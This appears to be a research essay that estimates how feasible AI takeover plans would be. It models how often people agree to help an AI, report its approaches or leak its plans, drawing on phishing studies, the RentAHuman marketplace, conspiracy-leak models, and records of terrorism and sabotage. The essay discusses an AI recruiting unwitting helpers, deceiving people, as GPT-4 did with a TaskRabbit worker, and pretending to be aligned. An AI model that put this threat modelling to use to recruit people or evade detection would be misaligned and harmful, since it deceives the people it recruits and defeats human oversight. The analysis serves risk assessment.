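Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested phishing messages on 7,741 people at a university. About 3.9% of recipients clicked on generic messages, 10.0% on messages tailored to them by an AI, and 24.2% on messages tailored by a human. According to the security-training company Phishing Tackle, only 100 people received the human-tailored messages, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 16% to 33%. The advantage of AI-tailored messages over generic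 ones is much more certain because it is based on far more people.

A smaller trial found much higher rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports sending emails to 101 people. Ordinary scam messages got clicks from 12% of recipients, while messages written entirely by AI and messages written by human experts each got 54%. If the trial divided its participants evenly among its four kinds of email, each group had about 25 people and the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between 54% and 10%. The two trials must differ in something besides luck, such as who received the emails or how closely they read them, so an estimate of *a* from a single trial could be wrong by a factor of five.

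In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants read AI-written phishing messages and chose what they would do. In 36.9% of 1,436 evaluations, they chose to open the link. These predictions don't resolve the disagreement, because the participants knew they were judging messages. Someone with a full inbox might never open the email, or might click without thinking.

Click rates from unsolicited messages are probably too high an estimate of how often people would agree to a longer task, such as collecting a package and driving it across town. Clicking takes a second and doesn't feel like agreeing to anything, while someone delivering a package has an hour to wonder about it.

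*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested how people responded to a real request from someone they had got to know. For seven days, 22 people texted with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) agreed to the AI's request, and about four (18%) agreed to the human's.

The samples are tiny, and the two partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. The 46% also leaves out ten people who withdrew. Their reasons were unrelated to the study, but an AI that needed a task done would have to count them as failures, which lowers the rate to about 31%. All the participants had also agreed to talk to each partner for at least fifteen minutes a day, which a stranger can't normally count on.

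The killing of Kim Jong-nam suggests that people may not become suspicious even when asked to do something far graver than installing an app. In February 2017, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they had believed they were making a prank video. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Siti Aisyah in March 2019. Doan Thi Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge the following month and was free by May.

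If the women were telling the truth, two people carried out an assassination without knowing it. The case shows that *a* is above zero even for a terrible act, as long as the act looks trivial to the person doing it. We can't tell how far above zero, because nobody outside the plot knows how many other people the organisers approached or how many refused. The organisers were also human, and the women said they had met them in person, so an AI confined to text would have been at some disadvantage.

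### Paid strangers who ask no questions

People who sign up for odd jobs are already inclined to say yes, so RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents can hire people, ought to be the best place to see how often they do. In December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

A profile isn't necessarily a worker, though. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. A researcher who downloaded the site's data in February reportedly found that over 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and that every profile showed zero bookings. Artificial Studio uses the story to advertise its AI tools, so its account warrants some caution.

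The best independent count comes from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They collected the site's 303 public listings on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site opened. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers. People had submitted 50,953 applications, about four for every place, but requesters had filled only 295 places. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but only two of those had a worker recorded.

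Mehta and Deshkumar also recorded 568,948 views of the listings, which works out to about nine applications per hundred views. This is the marketplace's closest equivalent to an acceptance rate for paid work, but it is rough. The same person may have viewed a listing several times, which would make the rate per person higher. But applying is free, and some applicants would never have turned up. One of the two researchers tried a job as a worker, following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof, and was never accepted or paid.

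The site seems to have been short of employers. Futurism's *Boss Moves* describes a reporter who offered to work through it for $20 an hour, then for $5, and heard nothing at either price. The company now reports more activity. Its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions paid data collection and a laundromat managed by an AI, though a company's own description is weak evidence of how many people it has hired.

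By October, some people were doing the jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing in Porto that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. The listing gave no reason, and someone did it. In Budapest, someone else earned $70 by spending two hours holding up a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job."

In fact a Hungarian artist had hired the sign-holder to try out the site. Most clients are apparently human. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé this, and the site's labels agree. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, counted them for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) and found that 676 of 779 listings were labelled human and 72 were labelled agent or bot. But outsiders can't check these labels. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings had arrived through channels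 meant for software, and the site had labelled all 99 as human. A person can use those channels too, so the number that came from an AI acting alone is unknown. Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a client was a person or an AI.

In an older example, from 2023, GPT-4 falsely told a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, and the worker then solved an online test meant to keep out bots. Safety testers were supervising the model.

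It seems safe to conclude that plenty of people will do a strange but harmless job for a little money without learning its purpose. It is less clear whether they would do a suspicious one. Mehta and Deshkumar tested screening rules that flagged about one listing in six for abuse, such as fraud. Clients presumably post such jobs because they expect somebody to accept, but the postings don't show how many people read them without accepting.

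### Can an AI win loyalty?

James Fodor doubts that an AI could manage large numbers of people. He argues that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler got people to follow their orders largely through personal presence, oratory and a record of success, and that an AI communicating by text or video would struggle to inspire the same conviction. It could put a human front man in charge, but would then depend on that person to keep everyone else loyal. It could use bribes and threats, but Fodor thinks successful leaders have not relied mainly on those, and a government can freeze the money. He also asks where an AI would learn to lead, since humans need years of practice with other people and many clever ones never become good at it.

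Fodor wrote before the persuasion experiments, which largely answer his last doubt. Ordinary commercial models were more persuasive in text than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In the romance-scam trial, participants rated the AI partner as more trustworthy than the human one and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Text alone can evidently produce attachment, at least in some people for a week.

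His main point holds up better, because installing an app is free and neither this trial nor the donation experiment asked anyone to take a serious risk. The same romance-scam study contains some evidence for Fodor's view. The researchers gathered accounts from 145 insiders at scam operations, who said that experienced human specialists handle the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums. These businesses already use chatbots every day and would save money by automating, yet they didn't trust software with the hardest request. They might now, because the interviews are at least a year old and AI has improved a lot since.

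But a takeover plan needs loyalty only in some roles. Fodor's argument matters for Karnofsky's human allies, who must stay on the AI's side for a long time and know roughly what they are helping with. It matters little for a courier or somebody who thinks they are filming a prank. The more roles an AI can fill with unwitting people, the less Fodor's objection weakens the plan.

### Can an AI rely on the people it hires?

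In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis), Adam Elkus instead argues that even people who cooperate are unreliable, and that a planner with no body has to rely on them both to act and to report what is happening. He compares this planner to Vladimir Putin before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned largely alone and depended on informants, spies and senior officers, who told him what he wanted to hear. He was clever and had a state at his disposal, but he still badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. Elkus also describes people gaming machines, such as Uber and Lyft drivers who coordinated to push up the prices an algorithm set.

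The evidence from RentAHuman supports his point fairly well. If the reported duplicates are real, an AI that trusted the site's profile count would have overestimated the number of potential workers by a factor of five. Listings were marked "completed" when nobody had filled them, and the sign in Budapest was also misleading.

Still, Putin's case may exaggerate the problem. His subordinates had careers to protect and a boss nobody could contradict, while a courier gains little by lying about a parcel. A client can also ask for proof that a simple task was done, as the one in Porto did. Elkus's argument is stronger where the client can't easily see the result, such as whether a technician followed every step of a procedure or an official raised a matter with the minister. Fodor thinks a takeover would need many tasks of this sort. Elkus grants that none of this decisively refutes takeover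 scenarios.

In the formula for *a*, Elkus's argument lowers the second factor, the chance that someone who agrees goes on to do the job. The formula counts a refusal and a false yes equally, as one failed approach, but a false yes is worse for the plan. If someone refuses, the AI knows that the role is still empty and can ask somebody else. If someone agrees, does nothing and reports success, the AI may not find out until the plan fails.

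### A range for each kind of helper

Each range below is a judgement of the probability that approaching one person once leads to a finished task, assuming the AI is about as persuasive as the models in these experiments.

| Kind of helper | Range for *a* | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting helper, for a task that looks ordinary | 5–40% | 10% clicked on AI-written emails in the large trial; 46% installed an app after a week of messages |
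| Paid helper who asks no questions, for an odd but lawful errand | 3–30% | About nine applications per hundred views on RentAHuman |
| Knowing accomplice | 0.01–1% | No direct measurement |

For unwitting helpers, the bottom of the range applies to a message sent to a stranger who has no reason to answer, and the top applies to a small favour for someone the helper has come to trust. I set the top below the 46% from the romance-scam trial because some participants dropped out and most roles would take more effort than installing an app.

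The range for paid helpers depends on who counts as having been asked. Perhaps more than half of the people who have already applied for a job would do it, but the rate is far lower among everyone who sees the advertisement. The wider group is the right one here, because someone who declines a strange offer can still tell others about it. The rate for an errand that looked illegal would be near the bottom of the range or below it.

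The figures for knowing accomplices are close to guesswork. The petition experiments suggest starting from the number of people who already sympathise. If one person in a thousand would welcome a takeover by AI, and one in ten of those would act on a request, *a* is 0.01%. Bribes, threats and false promises could bring in people who don't sympathise with the aim, so the range extends to 1%. A general rate is almost no help in predicting how a particular official would respond to a particular threat.

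A reader who expects AI to become much more persuasive can reasonably choose estimates above the top of the first two ranges. Going above the range for knowing accomplices is harder to justify, because none of the experiments tested whether persuasion can overcome a strong reason to refuse.

The sceptic's assumption of a 70% chance of filling each role, which gave the plan about a 12% chance overall, now looks generous to the AI. If the AI can approach only one person per role, and each of six unwitting helpers has a 40% chance of agreeing, the chance of filling every role is about 0.4%. At 5% each, it is about one in 64 million. If one of the six has to be a knowing accomplice, the chance is only about 0.01%, even with the most favourable figures in the table. A plan that allows one try per role is almost certain to fail at any of these rates, so the defenders' case depends almost entirely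 on the AI being able to ask again.

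## Estimating how often someone reveals the plan

Each person an AI asks for help may report it to the police, so the risk of exposure grows as it keeps asking until someone agrees. Those who agree may still reveal what they know months later. The first risk depends on how many people the AI asks, while the second depends on how many agree and how long they must keep the secret, so the two need separate estimates.

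The *report rate*, *r*, is the probability that one approach leads the person to alert others. It applies to everyone the AI asks, including people who refuse. If the AI makes n approaches and people decide independently:

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

If each approach has a 2% chance (*r*) of being reported, the chance of at least one report across twenty approaches is 33%. The formula doesn't include time because someone who finds a request alarming will probably report it soon or not at all.

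A *leak* is a disclosure, deliberate or accidental, by someone the AI has already recruited. The risk depends on how many recruits there are and how long they have to keep quiet, so it makes sense to measure it per person per year. If an AI asks 200 people for help and recruits two, any of the 200 could report the request, but only the two recruits could leak. If a plan needs fifty people to stay silent for three years, leaks may be a bigger problem than reports.

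Whether discovery would stop an AI is a separate question from how often people tell.

### Grimes's model of leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) made the best-known attempt to estimate how often conspirators leak a secret. He wanted to show that a plot such as faking the moon landings would have involved so many people that somebody would have given it away. He assumed that conspirators generally try to keep the secret, that a leak by any one of them exposes the plot, and that leaks are rare and independent. He left out discovery by outsiders.

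The derivation is short:

1. Each conspirator has a probability p of leaking in a given year, and so a probability 1 − p of keeping quiet.
2. If there are N conspirators, the probability that all of them keep quiet for the year is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.
3. The probability of at least one leak in the year is therefore φ = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.
4. Grimes uses φ as the average number of leaks per year. For rare, independent events that happen at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the probability of none in t years is e<sup>−tφ</sup>.
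5. The probability of at least one leak in t years is whatever remains.

Written out in full, with exp(x) meaning e<sup>x</sup>:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>))

When p × N is small, this is very close to p × N × t. Ten people keeping a secret for two years are then about as likely to reveal it as twenty people keeping it for one year.

Because a probability can't exceed 1, step 4 keeps the formula from allowing more than one leak a year on average, even in a plot with a million members. It therefore takes at least three years to reach a 95% chance of a leak. For a cancer cure suppressed by drug companies with 714,000 staff, Grimes calculated 3.17 years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) redid the calculation in weeks and got only 45 weeks for a cover-up by drug companies with 887,000 staff. The second group is somewhat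 larger, but most of the difference comes from using weeks instead of years. For a group of twenty, the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

### Three scandals and a correction

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that did come out. He assumed that by the time of exposure each had at least a 50% chance of having failed, and worked backwards to the lowest p consistent with that:

p > 1 − (1 − (ln 2)/t)<sup>1/N</sup>

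| Case | People | Years until exposure | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |

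The lowest figure means about one person in 245,000 gives the secret away each year, and the highest means about one in 4,100. Grimes applied the lowest to the conspiracy theories because it was the most favorable to them. Even so, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of a leak within 3.68 years. To keep the chance of a leak below 5% for ten years, a plot could have no more than 1,257 members.

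Grimes had also modelled plots whose members gradually die off, using a formula that is correct only when the rate of leaks stays constant. Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that in the resulting curves, the probability that the plot had already failed fell over time, which is impossible. In March, Grimes (2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over the whole period in *Correction*. The correction did not affect the formula for a constant number of conspirators, which is the one a takeover estimate needs.

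The numbers used in the formula are a bigger worry. In the discussion after nmrqip's comment, Martin Robbins objected that one of the three values of p is more than fifty times the other two, so nobody could derive a general value from them. Richard Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none. That is a fair defence of publishing the estimates, but it gives little reason to rely on them.

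### Twenty accomplices for one year

Suppose a takeover plan needs twenty knowing accomplices to keep quiet for a year. With the highest of Grimes's three values:

φ = 1 − (1 − 0.000245)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.0049

L = 1 − exp(−0.0049) ≈ 0.5%

With the lowest value, the chance of a leak is about one in 12,000. Even with the highest, the plan would need about 4,800 accomplices for the chance of a leak within the year to reach 50%. A coup with a thousand soldiers who knew the secret, roughly the size of the smaller successful coups, would have about a 20% chance of a leak. On these figures, leaks add very little to the sceptic's case unless the plan involves a very large number of people who know its purpose.

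But Grimes intended his values of p as lower bounds. He counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency as conspirators, although he thought far fewer knew about PRISM, because a larger N gives a smaller p. In the FBI case, he used the whole forensic staff of 500, but only 28 analysts were directly involved in the discredited hair comparisons. Counting only those 28 raises p to about 0.44% a year, and raises the risk from twenty accomplices from 0.5% to 8%.

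Hagen (2022) similarly argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the size of an institution is almost no guide to how many of its employees know a particular secret. He also cites the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who noticed that none of the three people who exposed these scandals was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst revealed fraud at the FBI that he had taken no part in, Peter Buxtun learned about Tuskegee through his job in the health service, and Edward Snowden came across the surveillance programmes as a contractor. Their cases are evidence of how often honest employees discover and expose something terrible, rather than how often accomplices have second thoughts and reveal the plan.

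Several people had also spoken up before these secrets came out. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. A group that included a health service employee wrote to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* about Tuskegee, and nothing happened. An AT&T technician and two National Security Agency employees disclosed parts of the surveillance before Snowden did, without much effect. Grimes's model excludes these attempts because it counts only the leak that succeeded. For a takeover estimate, this means his p already combines the rate at which people leak with the *stopping probability*, *f*, which is the chance that a given report or leak ends the plan. Multiplying his p by *f* would count *f* twice and make the plan seem less likely to be stopped than the evidence suggests.

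### Employees are a poor guide to recruited strangers

Most people in Grimes's three cases worked for an established institution that had hired them for ordinary reasons, paid them every month and, at the National Security Agency, vetted them for their ability to keep secrets. Many probably thought the work was legitimate, or at least someone else's responsibility, and employees who spoke out risked their careers.

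A stranger recruited for a crime has no career or colleagues to protect, and might win leniency by going to the police first. Police also investigate crimes, whereas nobody outside the health service investigated Tuskegee for decades. These differences suggest that accomplices would leak much more often than the employees in Grimes's cases did.

Some differences would instead lower the leak rate for strangers. Confessing to a crime can mean prison, which gives an accomplice a strong reason to keep quiet. A recruit who has only exchanged messages with an anonymous client might also have little proof. Snowden succeeded where others had failed largely because he had documents. On balance, the leak rate should still be higher for strangers, probably much higher, but the three scandals can't show by how much.

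### Small plots and plots that nobody found

Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, uses the name "argument from loose lips" for the claim that a plot can't be real because somebody would have talked. Ross accepts that the argument has some force against enormous plots, such as a worldwide agreement among climate scientists to fake their data, but argues that it fails against small ones, provided they never need to add members. By Grimes's own method, a plot with 100 members has only about a 4% chance of being exposed in a century, and the chance would take more than 7,000 years to reach 95%.

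This is the most important limit for takeover scenarios, because a plan with six or twenty human roles is a small plot. Small plots may still be exposed, however. The 4% depends on Grimes's lowest p, which Ross uses only for the sake of argument and thinks nobody can justify. Grimes mentions Watergate, a fairly small conspiracy that was exposed quickly, as a reason to think the true p is usually higher. Ross's proviso also matters, because an AI that starts with a few allies and gains more as it goes, as in Karnofsky's scenario, does need to add members.

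Ross also argues that a general belief that big secrets come out eventually has no bearing on a plot that began last month. Only a calculation that includes a leak rate, like Grimes's, can deal with a new plot. A takeover plan needs secrecy only until it has worked. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, similarly argues that many plots succeed with temporary, imperfect secrecy, so a plot that came out later may still have achieved its aim.

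Ross also argues that good evidence of a particular plot can outweigh a low estimated chance that such a plot would stay secret. Someone who sees their own lottery numbers on television should believe they have won, even though winning was extremely unlikely beforehand. Leak rates are therefore useful for judging a scenario in advance but a poor reason to dismiss signs that one is under way.

Ross also doubts the formula's assumption of independence. A person who has kept a secret for ten years will probably keep it for an eleventh, and conspirators can threaten each other into silence. Both effects make it more likely that everyone keeps quiet than the formula implies. Threats would be less effective among people who have never met. An arrest may have the opposite effect on such a group, since it can persuade several people to talk at once.

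Hagen's main objection is that Grimes's sample may be biased. Grimes could use only plots that were exposed, since nobody can list the ones that weren't. If well-kept secrets differ from badly kept ones, the exposed plots make conspirators look less discreet than they are. Hagen points to intelligence agencies, which presumably run secret operations all the time and seldom have them exposed. Grimes had acknowledged this possible bias but believed his cautious choices elsewhere more than made up for it.

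It is unclear who is right, because Hagen shows the direction of the bias but not its size. He also agrees that a bigger plot is more likely to be exposed, other things being equal. His argument does rule out one popular form of the sceptic's case, which cites a list of famous failures as proof that plots usually fail. A better record would also include plots that succeeded.

### Terrorist plots, foiled and completed

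Terrorism provides such a record because successful attacks are hard to miss, although failed plots are easier to overlook. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley call the tendency of plots to derail before anyone carries them out "plot attrition", and they warn that researchers who count only completed attacks can reach the wrong conclusions.

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers both kinds. It found 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, of which 15 succeeded completely and another ten had some success. Intervention at least partly foiled 82% of the plots.

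Two-thirds of the plots involved one person and another sixth involved two, which leaves about twenty with three or more. By Grimes's figures, almost no plots this small should have been exposed. The comparison isn't exact, since his model excludes discovery by outsiders, and surveillance and informants account for about 65% of the foiled plots. Tip-offs from the community started the investigation in 13 cases, and tip-offs from family in three. Still, those 16 cases are about 13% of the 121 plots, which is far above anything in Grimes's range.

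Contact with other people seems to have been especially dangerous for plotters. Only 14% of the plots were by true lone attackers, who had no outside guidance and no face-to-face dealings with fellow conspirators or supposed sympathisers. Among those START classed as definite or possible lone attackers, 63% had some success. These percentages imply about 12 successes in 19 plots, which leaves 13 successes among the other 102, or about 13%. Two-thirds of all plots had only one perpetrator, so many of these must be in the less successful group, and a sole perpetrator can still have told somebody about the plot.

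That supports the sceptic and bears on *r* at least as much as on leaks. Of the 114 plots for which START could tell, the authorities discovered 61 when the plotters were still only communicating their intentions. Some of the plotters were talking to an informant or an undercover officer. Anyone seeking knowing accomplices in a group the police are watching may have a very high chance of approaching the wrong person.

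There are two reasons not to apply the 82% directly to an AI. First, undercover officers gave some plotters fake weapons and then arrested them, which critics have questioned as possible entrapment. Some of those plots might have come to nothing without the officers, so counting them may inflate the share foiled by the authorities. Second, American police and intelligence agencies were searching hard for jihadists throughout this period. An AI's first approaches might attract much less attention, though a warning shot could change this.

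### Saboteurs recruited online

The closest match to a takeover plan's helpers may be the people Russia has recruited, often over the internet, to commit sabotage in Europe since 2022, though Russia denies involvement. The organisers are far away, most of the recruits are amateurs, and some don't know whom they are working for.

In their first count, reported by DW, researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC found 110 such incidents up to July 2025. Perpetrators carried out 89, and the authorities foiled 21. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) raised the total to 151 by February 2026 and identified 172 perpetrators. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and roughly 90% acted with at least one other person.

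On the European list, the perpetrators carried out about 81% of the known plots, even though most perpetrators worked in groups. In the jihadist record, only 21% had any success. Part of the difference is in the counting. The researchers thought the true number of foiled plots was probably much higher, because intelligence services don't always announce them. The acts on the European list were also less serious on average. They included arson and explosives, but also stickers, graffiti and green paint. A person who would report a planned massacre might not bother to report planned vandalism.

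It is hard to say what share of the saboteurs the authorities caught. Some of the researchers' 172 people are still at large. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and investigators there rarely identify the perpetrators, though some of those attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia.

Arrests have not ended the campaign. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* cites a separate count of serious incidents, which rose from two in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. ICCT wrote in February 2026 that the campaign had not abated, and Sahuquillo's *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (2026) described it as still going on in October. But the sponsor is a state that European police can't arrest, and its campaign consists of many separate acts. A takeover plan that needs every role filled might be much more fragile.

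One case in Sahuquillo's account involved both unwitting helpers and a knowing accomplice. In March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. British investigators concluded that the three didn't know they were working for Russia, though Dylan Earl, who had organised the attack, did. The three knew they were committing arson, but not who the client was or what the attack was for. Investigators still traced the attack to its sponsor, but only after the warehouse had burned.

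### What Ukraine's hotline says about *r*

The researchers counted plots and perpetrators rather than requests, so these records don't show how often people report an approach, and they omit anyone who ignored a message. In *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, the director of an Estonian defence institute says that mass recruitment over social media has a very low success rate. OCCRP adds that many more attempts probably never come to light.

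Ukraine comes closest to measuring reports, because its security service, the SBU, runs a chatbot where people can report attempts to recruit them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025) reported that more than 600 people had been detained over 18 months. The number of reports had passed 18,000 by February 2026 (LB.ua, 2026).

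The number of recruits has to be inferred. InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026) gives an SBU figure of 365 minors recruited between 2024 and 2026, about 26.4% of all recruits. That implies about 1,380 recruits in total, or 13 reports per recruit. The earlier figures give about eight reports per person detained.

If every report came from a different person and the SBU knew of every recruit, r would be about 13 times the rate at which people agreed. If one person in 200 agreed, r would be 6.5%, and if one in 1,000 agreed, 1.3%. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. The SBU can't count recruits it hasn't found, so the true ratio of reports to recruits may be lower, and the two counts cover different periods.

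Ukrainians also have unusually good reasons to report. Their country is at war with the recruiter, the SBU advertises the chatbot nationwide, and schools teach pupils about the danger. People elsewhere would presumably report an odd request from an unknown client less often. Even in Ukraine, reporting hasn't stopped the sabotage. According to the Ukrainian news site Most, the SBU recorded more than 300 Russian sabotage and terrorist incidents in the first part of 2026, of which the authorities uncovered 249 and prevented 84.

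### Ranges for reports and leaks

The table gives a judgement for each kind of helper. A report or leak counts if it reaches someone able to act on it, even if they do nothing. Telling a friend about a strange job doesn't count.

| Kind of helper | r, per approach | Leaks, per recruit per year | What the person could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting helper, for a task that looks ordinary | 0.01–1% | 0.01–1% | That one task seemed odd |
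| Paid helper who asks no questions | 0.1–10% | 0.1–5% | A suspicious job and an unknown client |
| Knowing accomplice | 1–50% | 0.4–20% | The aim of the plan |

The figures for unwitting helpers have the least evidence behind them. They are low because helpers who haven't noticed anything wrong have nothing to report. For paid helpers, the top of the range for r is appropriate when the task looks criminal and the authorities have asked the public to watch for such offers, as they have in Ukraine.

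For knowing accomplices, r could be as low as 1% because many people would dismiss a message from an AI planning a takeover as spam or a joke. It could also be very high if the AI had to convince people that it was serious, or if some of the people it approached were informants. The bottom of the leak range comes from the FBI case, counting 28 analysts instead of 500 staff. The top is somewhat above the 13% of jihadist plots in which a tip-off started the investigation, since surveillance probably stopped other plots before anyone could report them.

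These ranges give a higher chance of a leak than Grimes's highest value, which gave 0.5% for twenty accomplices over one year. At 0.4% per person, the chance is about 8%, and at 20% it is about 99%. (Both figures use 1 − (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>, because Grimes's formula reaches its limit of one leak a year when p is large.) With only two accomplices, the chance ranges from about 1% to 36%. Leaks are therefore a serious problem for a plan with many accomplices if the jihadist record is a fair guide, and a modest one if accomplices are as discreet as the FBI's analysts.

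Unwitting helpers lower both risks. In Grimes's model, N is the number of people who know about the deception, so a plan with two accomplices and eighteen unwitting helpers has an N of two. The eighteen can still draw attention to their tasks, and they may work out the truth later. The women who attacked Kim Jong-nam could tell the police about the supposed prank only after he was dead. Such a late disclosure threatens the plan only if the remaining steps still depend on secrecy.

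Knowing accomplices and unwitting helpers differ most in how many reports the AI should expect, because it has to ask more people when fewer agree. On the figures most favourable to the AI, 1% of people agree to become knowing accomplices and 1% report the approach, so it can expect one report for every accomplice it gains. Judging by the Ukrainian figures, the ratio could easily be ten times worse. For unwitting helpers, even on the least favourable figures (5% agree and 1% report), the AI can expect one report for every five people who do the task.

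## Allowing for repeated and parallel attempts

A takeover plan in which the AI can approach only one person for each role almost always fails at realistic acceptance rates. The benefit of repeated or parallel attempts depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the AI's chances, and on whether attempts fail for separate reasons or all for the same one.

### The disjunctive reply

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who wrote about AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, gives the reply in its broadest form. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, he agrees with critics that the usual takeover story contains many burdensome details. In that story, a research group builds an AI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala proposes considering many stories together, since only one of them has to come true for there to be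 a catastrophe.

The AI might not have to be superintelligent, for example, if it were good enough at manipulating people, breaking into computers or biological warfare. It might not have to escape either, because its owners could release it to make money or because they trusted it. Or it could remain an official adviser whose advice had never been wrong, so nobody would risk their job by going against it. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala counted four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humans and noted that one AI could use more than one.

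For human helpers, the kind of route may matter more than the number of these routes. In one of Sotala's examples, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI until the company is too powerful for anyone to stop. Google's staff would fill the plan's roles as part of their ordinary jobs, so the AI would hardly need to approach anybody. That is a reply to the sceptic's first premise, about how many roles a plan has, and it would work even if this were the only route.

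Sotala also expects some AIs to make attempts that will probably fail. An AI that thinks a rival is about to act may do better to move early, even at poor odds, than to wait until its odds are worse. He imagines several weak AIs doing catastrophic damage before people contain them. Such competition would increase the number of attempts but lower the average chance that each one succeeds.

Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), uses "disjunctive" in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* to mean that humanity could fail in many ways, not that an AI could ask many people for help. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because so many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Researchers have to solve alignment in time, the organisation that builds the first AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones, and its rivals have to leave it enough time to do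 so.

One commenter objected that Soares treats an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the game of Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly lists several advantages, such as speed, any one of which might be enough for AI to outperform people in science and engineering. A sceptic who doubts plans with human helpers can accept all these reasons to expect a very capable AI, because we can't infer from them how often a stranger would agree to help it or would call the police.

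Max Harms comes closer to an argument about the number of attempts. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he points out that even if the vast majority of superintelligent AIs were aligned, a single rogue might seize power by threatening everyone with a terrible enough weapon. Humanity would then have to be safe from every superintelligent AI.

The most direct claim about how many plans an AI could pursue comes from forum discussions that compare takeover to chess. Human players tend to stick with one line of attack, while a chess program may change direction from one move to the next. Human armies also need a simple strategy, because thousands of people have to coordinate around it. An AI with much more working memory could pursue a thousand plans at once, with separate plans for each country, and sacrifice one plan when that helped another.

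### What extra plans cost

One answer is that planning may be difficult for the first dangerous systems. Agents built on language models have been comparatively weak at making plans and recovering when plans go wrong, so the earliest AIs able to threaten humanity might plan less than people do. This weakness may not last long. *CUA-SWE* (2026) had AI agents attempt each visual software task three times. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in all three attempts on 3.4% of the game tasks, and GPT-6-Astra did so on 34.5%. These tasks are not takeover plots, but an agent that usually completes its steps also needs fewer plans.

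Another answer is that gathering allies conflicts with hiding. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* describes an escaped AI that has to stay hidden, improve itself and collect resources, including money, computing power and allies. Both training runs and collecting resources could give the AI away. It could alternate between hiding and recruiting, but this would take time, and other AI projects would keep advancing. A commenter replied that large training runs are easy to keep quiet, since several AI companies have revealed nothing about theirs. The author answered that the data centres presumably know who their customers are.

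The commenter's examples are registered companies that can legally buy computing power, so they are weak evidence about what an escaped AI could do. The post concludes that an escaped AI would probably lose to one that pretends to be aligned and forms a pact with the owner of a large AI company. The AI in the pact would have little to hide except its intentions. The conflict between recruiting and hiding is therefore a strong objection to plans that begin with an escape, but a much weaker one to plans in which people hand over power voluntarily.

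If an AI does need to recruit, the conflict limits how many approaches it can make. That limit depends mainly on the report rate, as a few simple calculations show. Any number in them without a source is illustrative.

### When another attempt costs nothing

Suppose that nobody reports anything, that the AI can always tell whether a role is still empty, and that people decide independently. If each approach succeeds with probability *a*, then *n* approaches all fail with probability (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>, which gives:

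P(one role filled) = 1 − (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>

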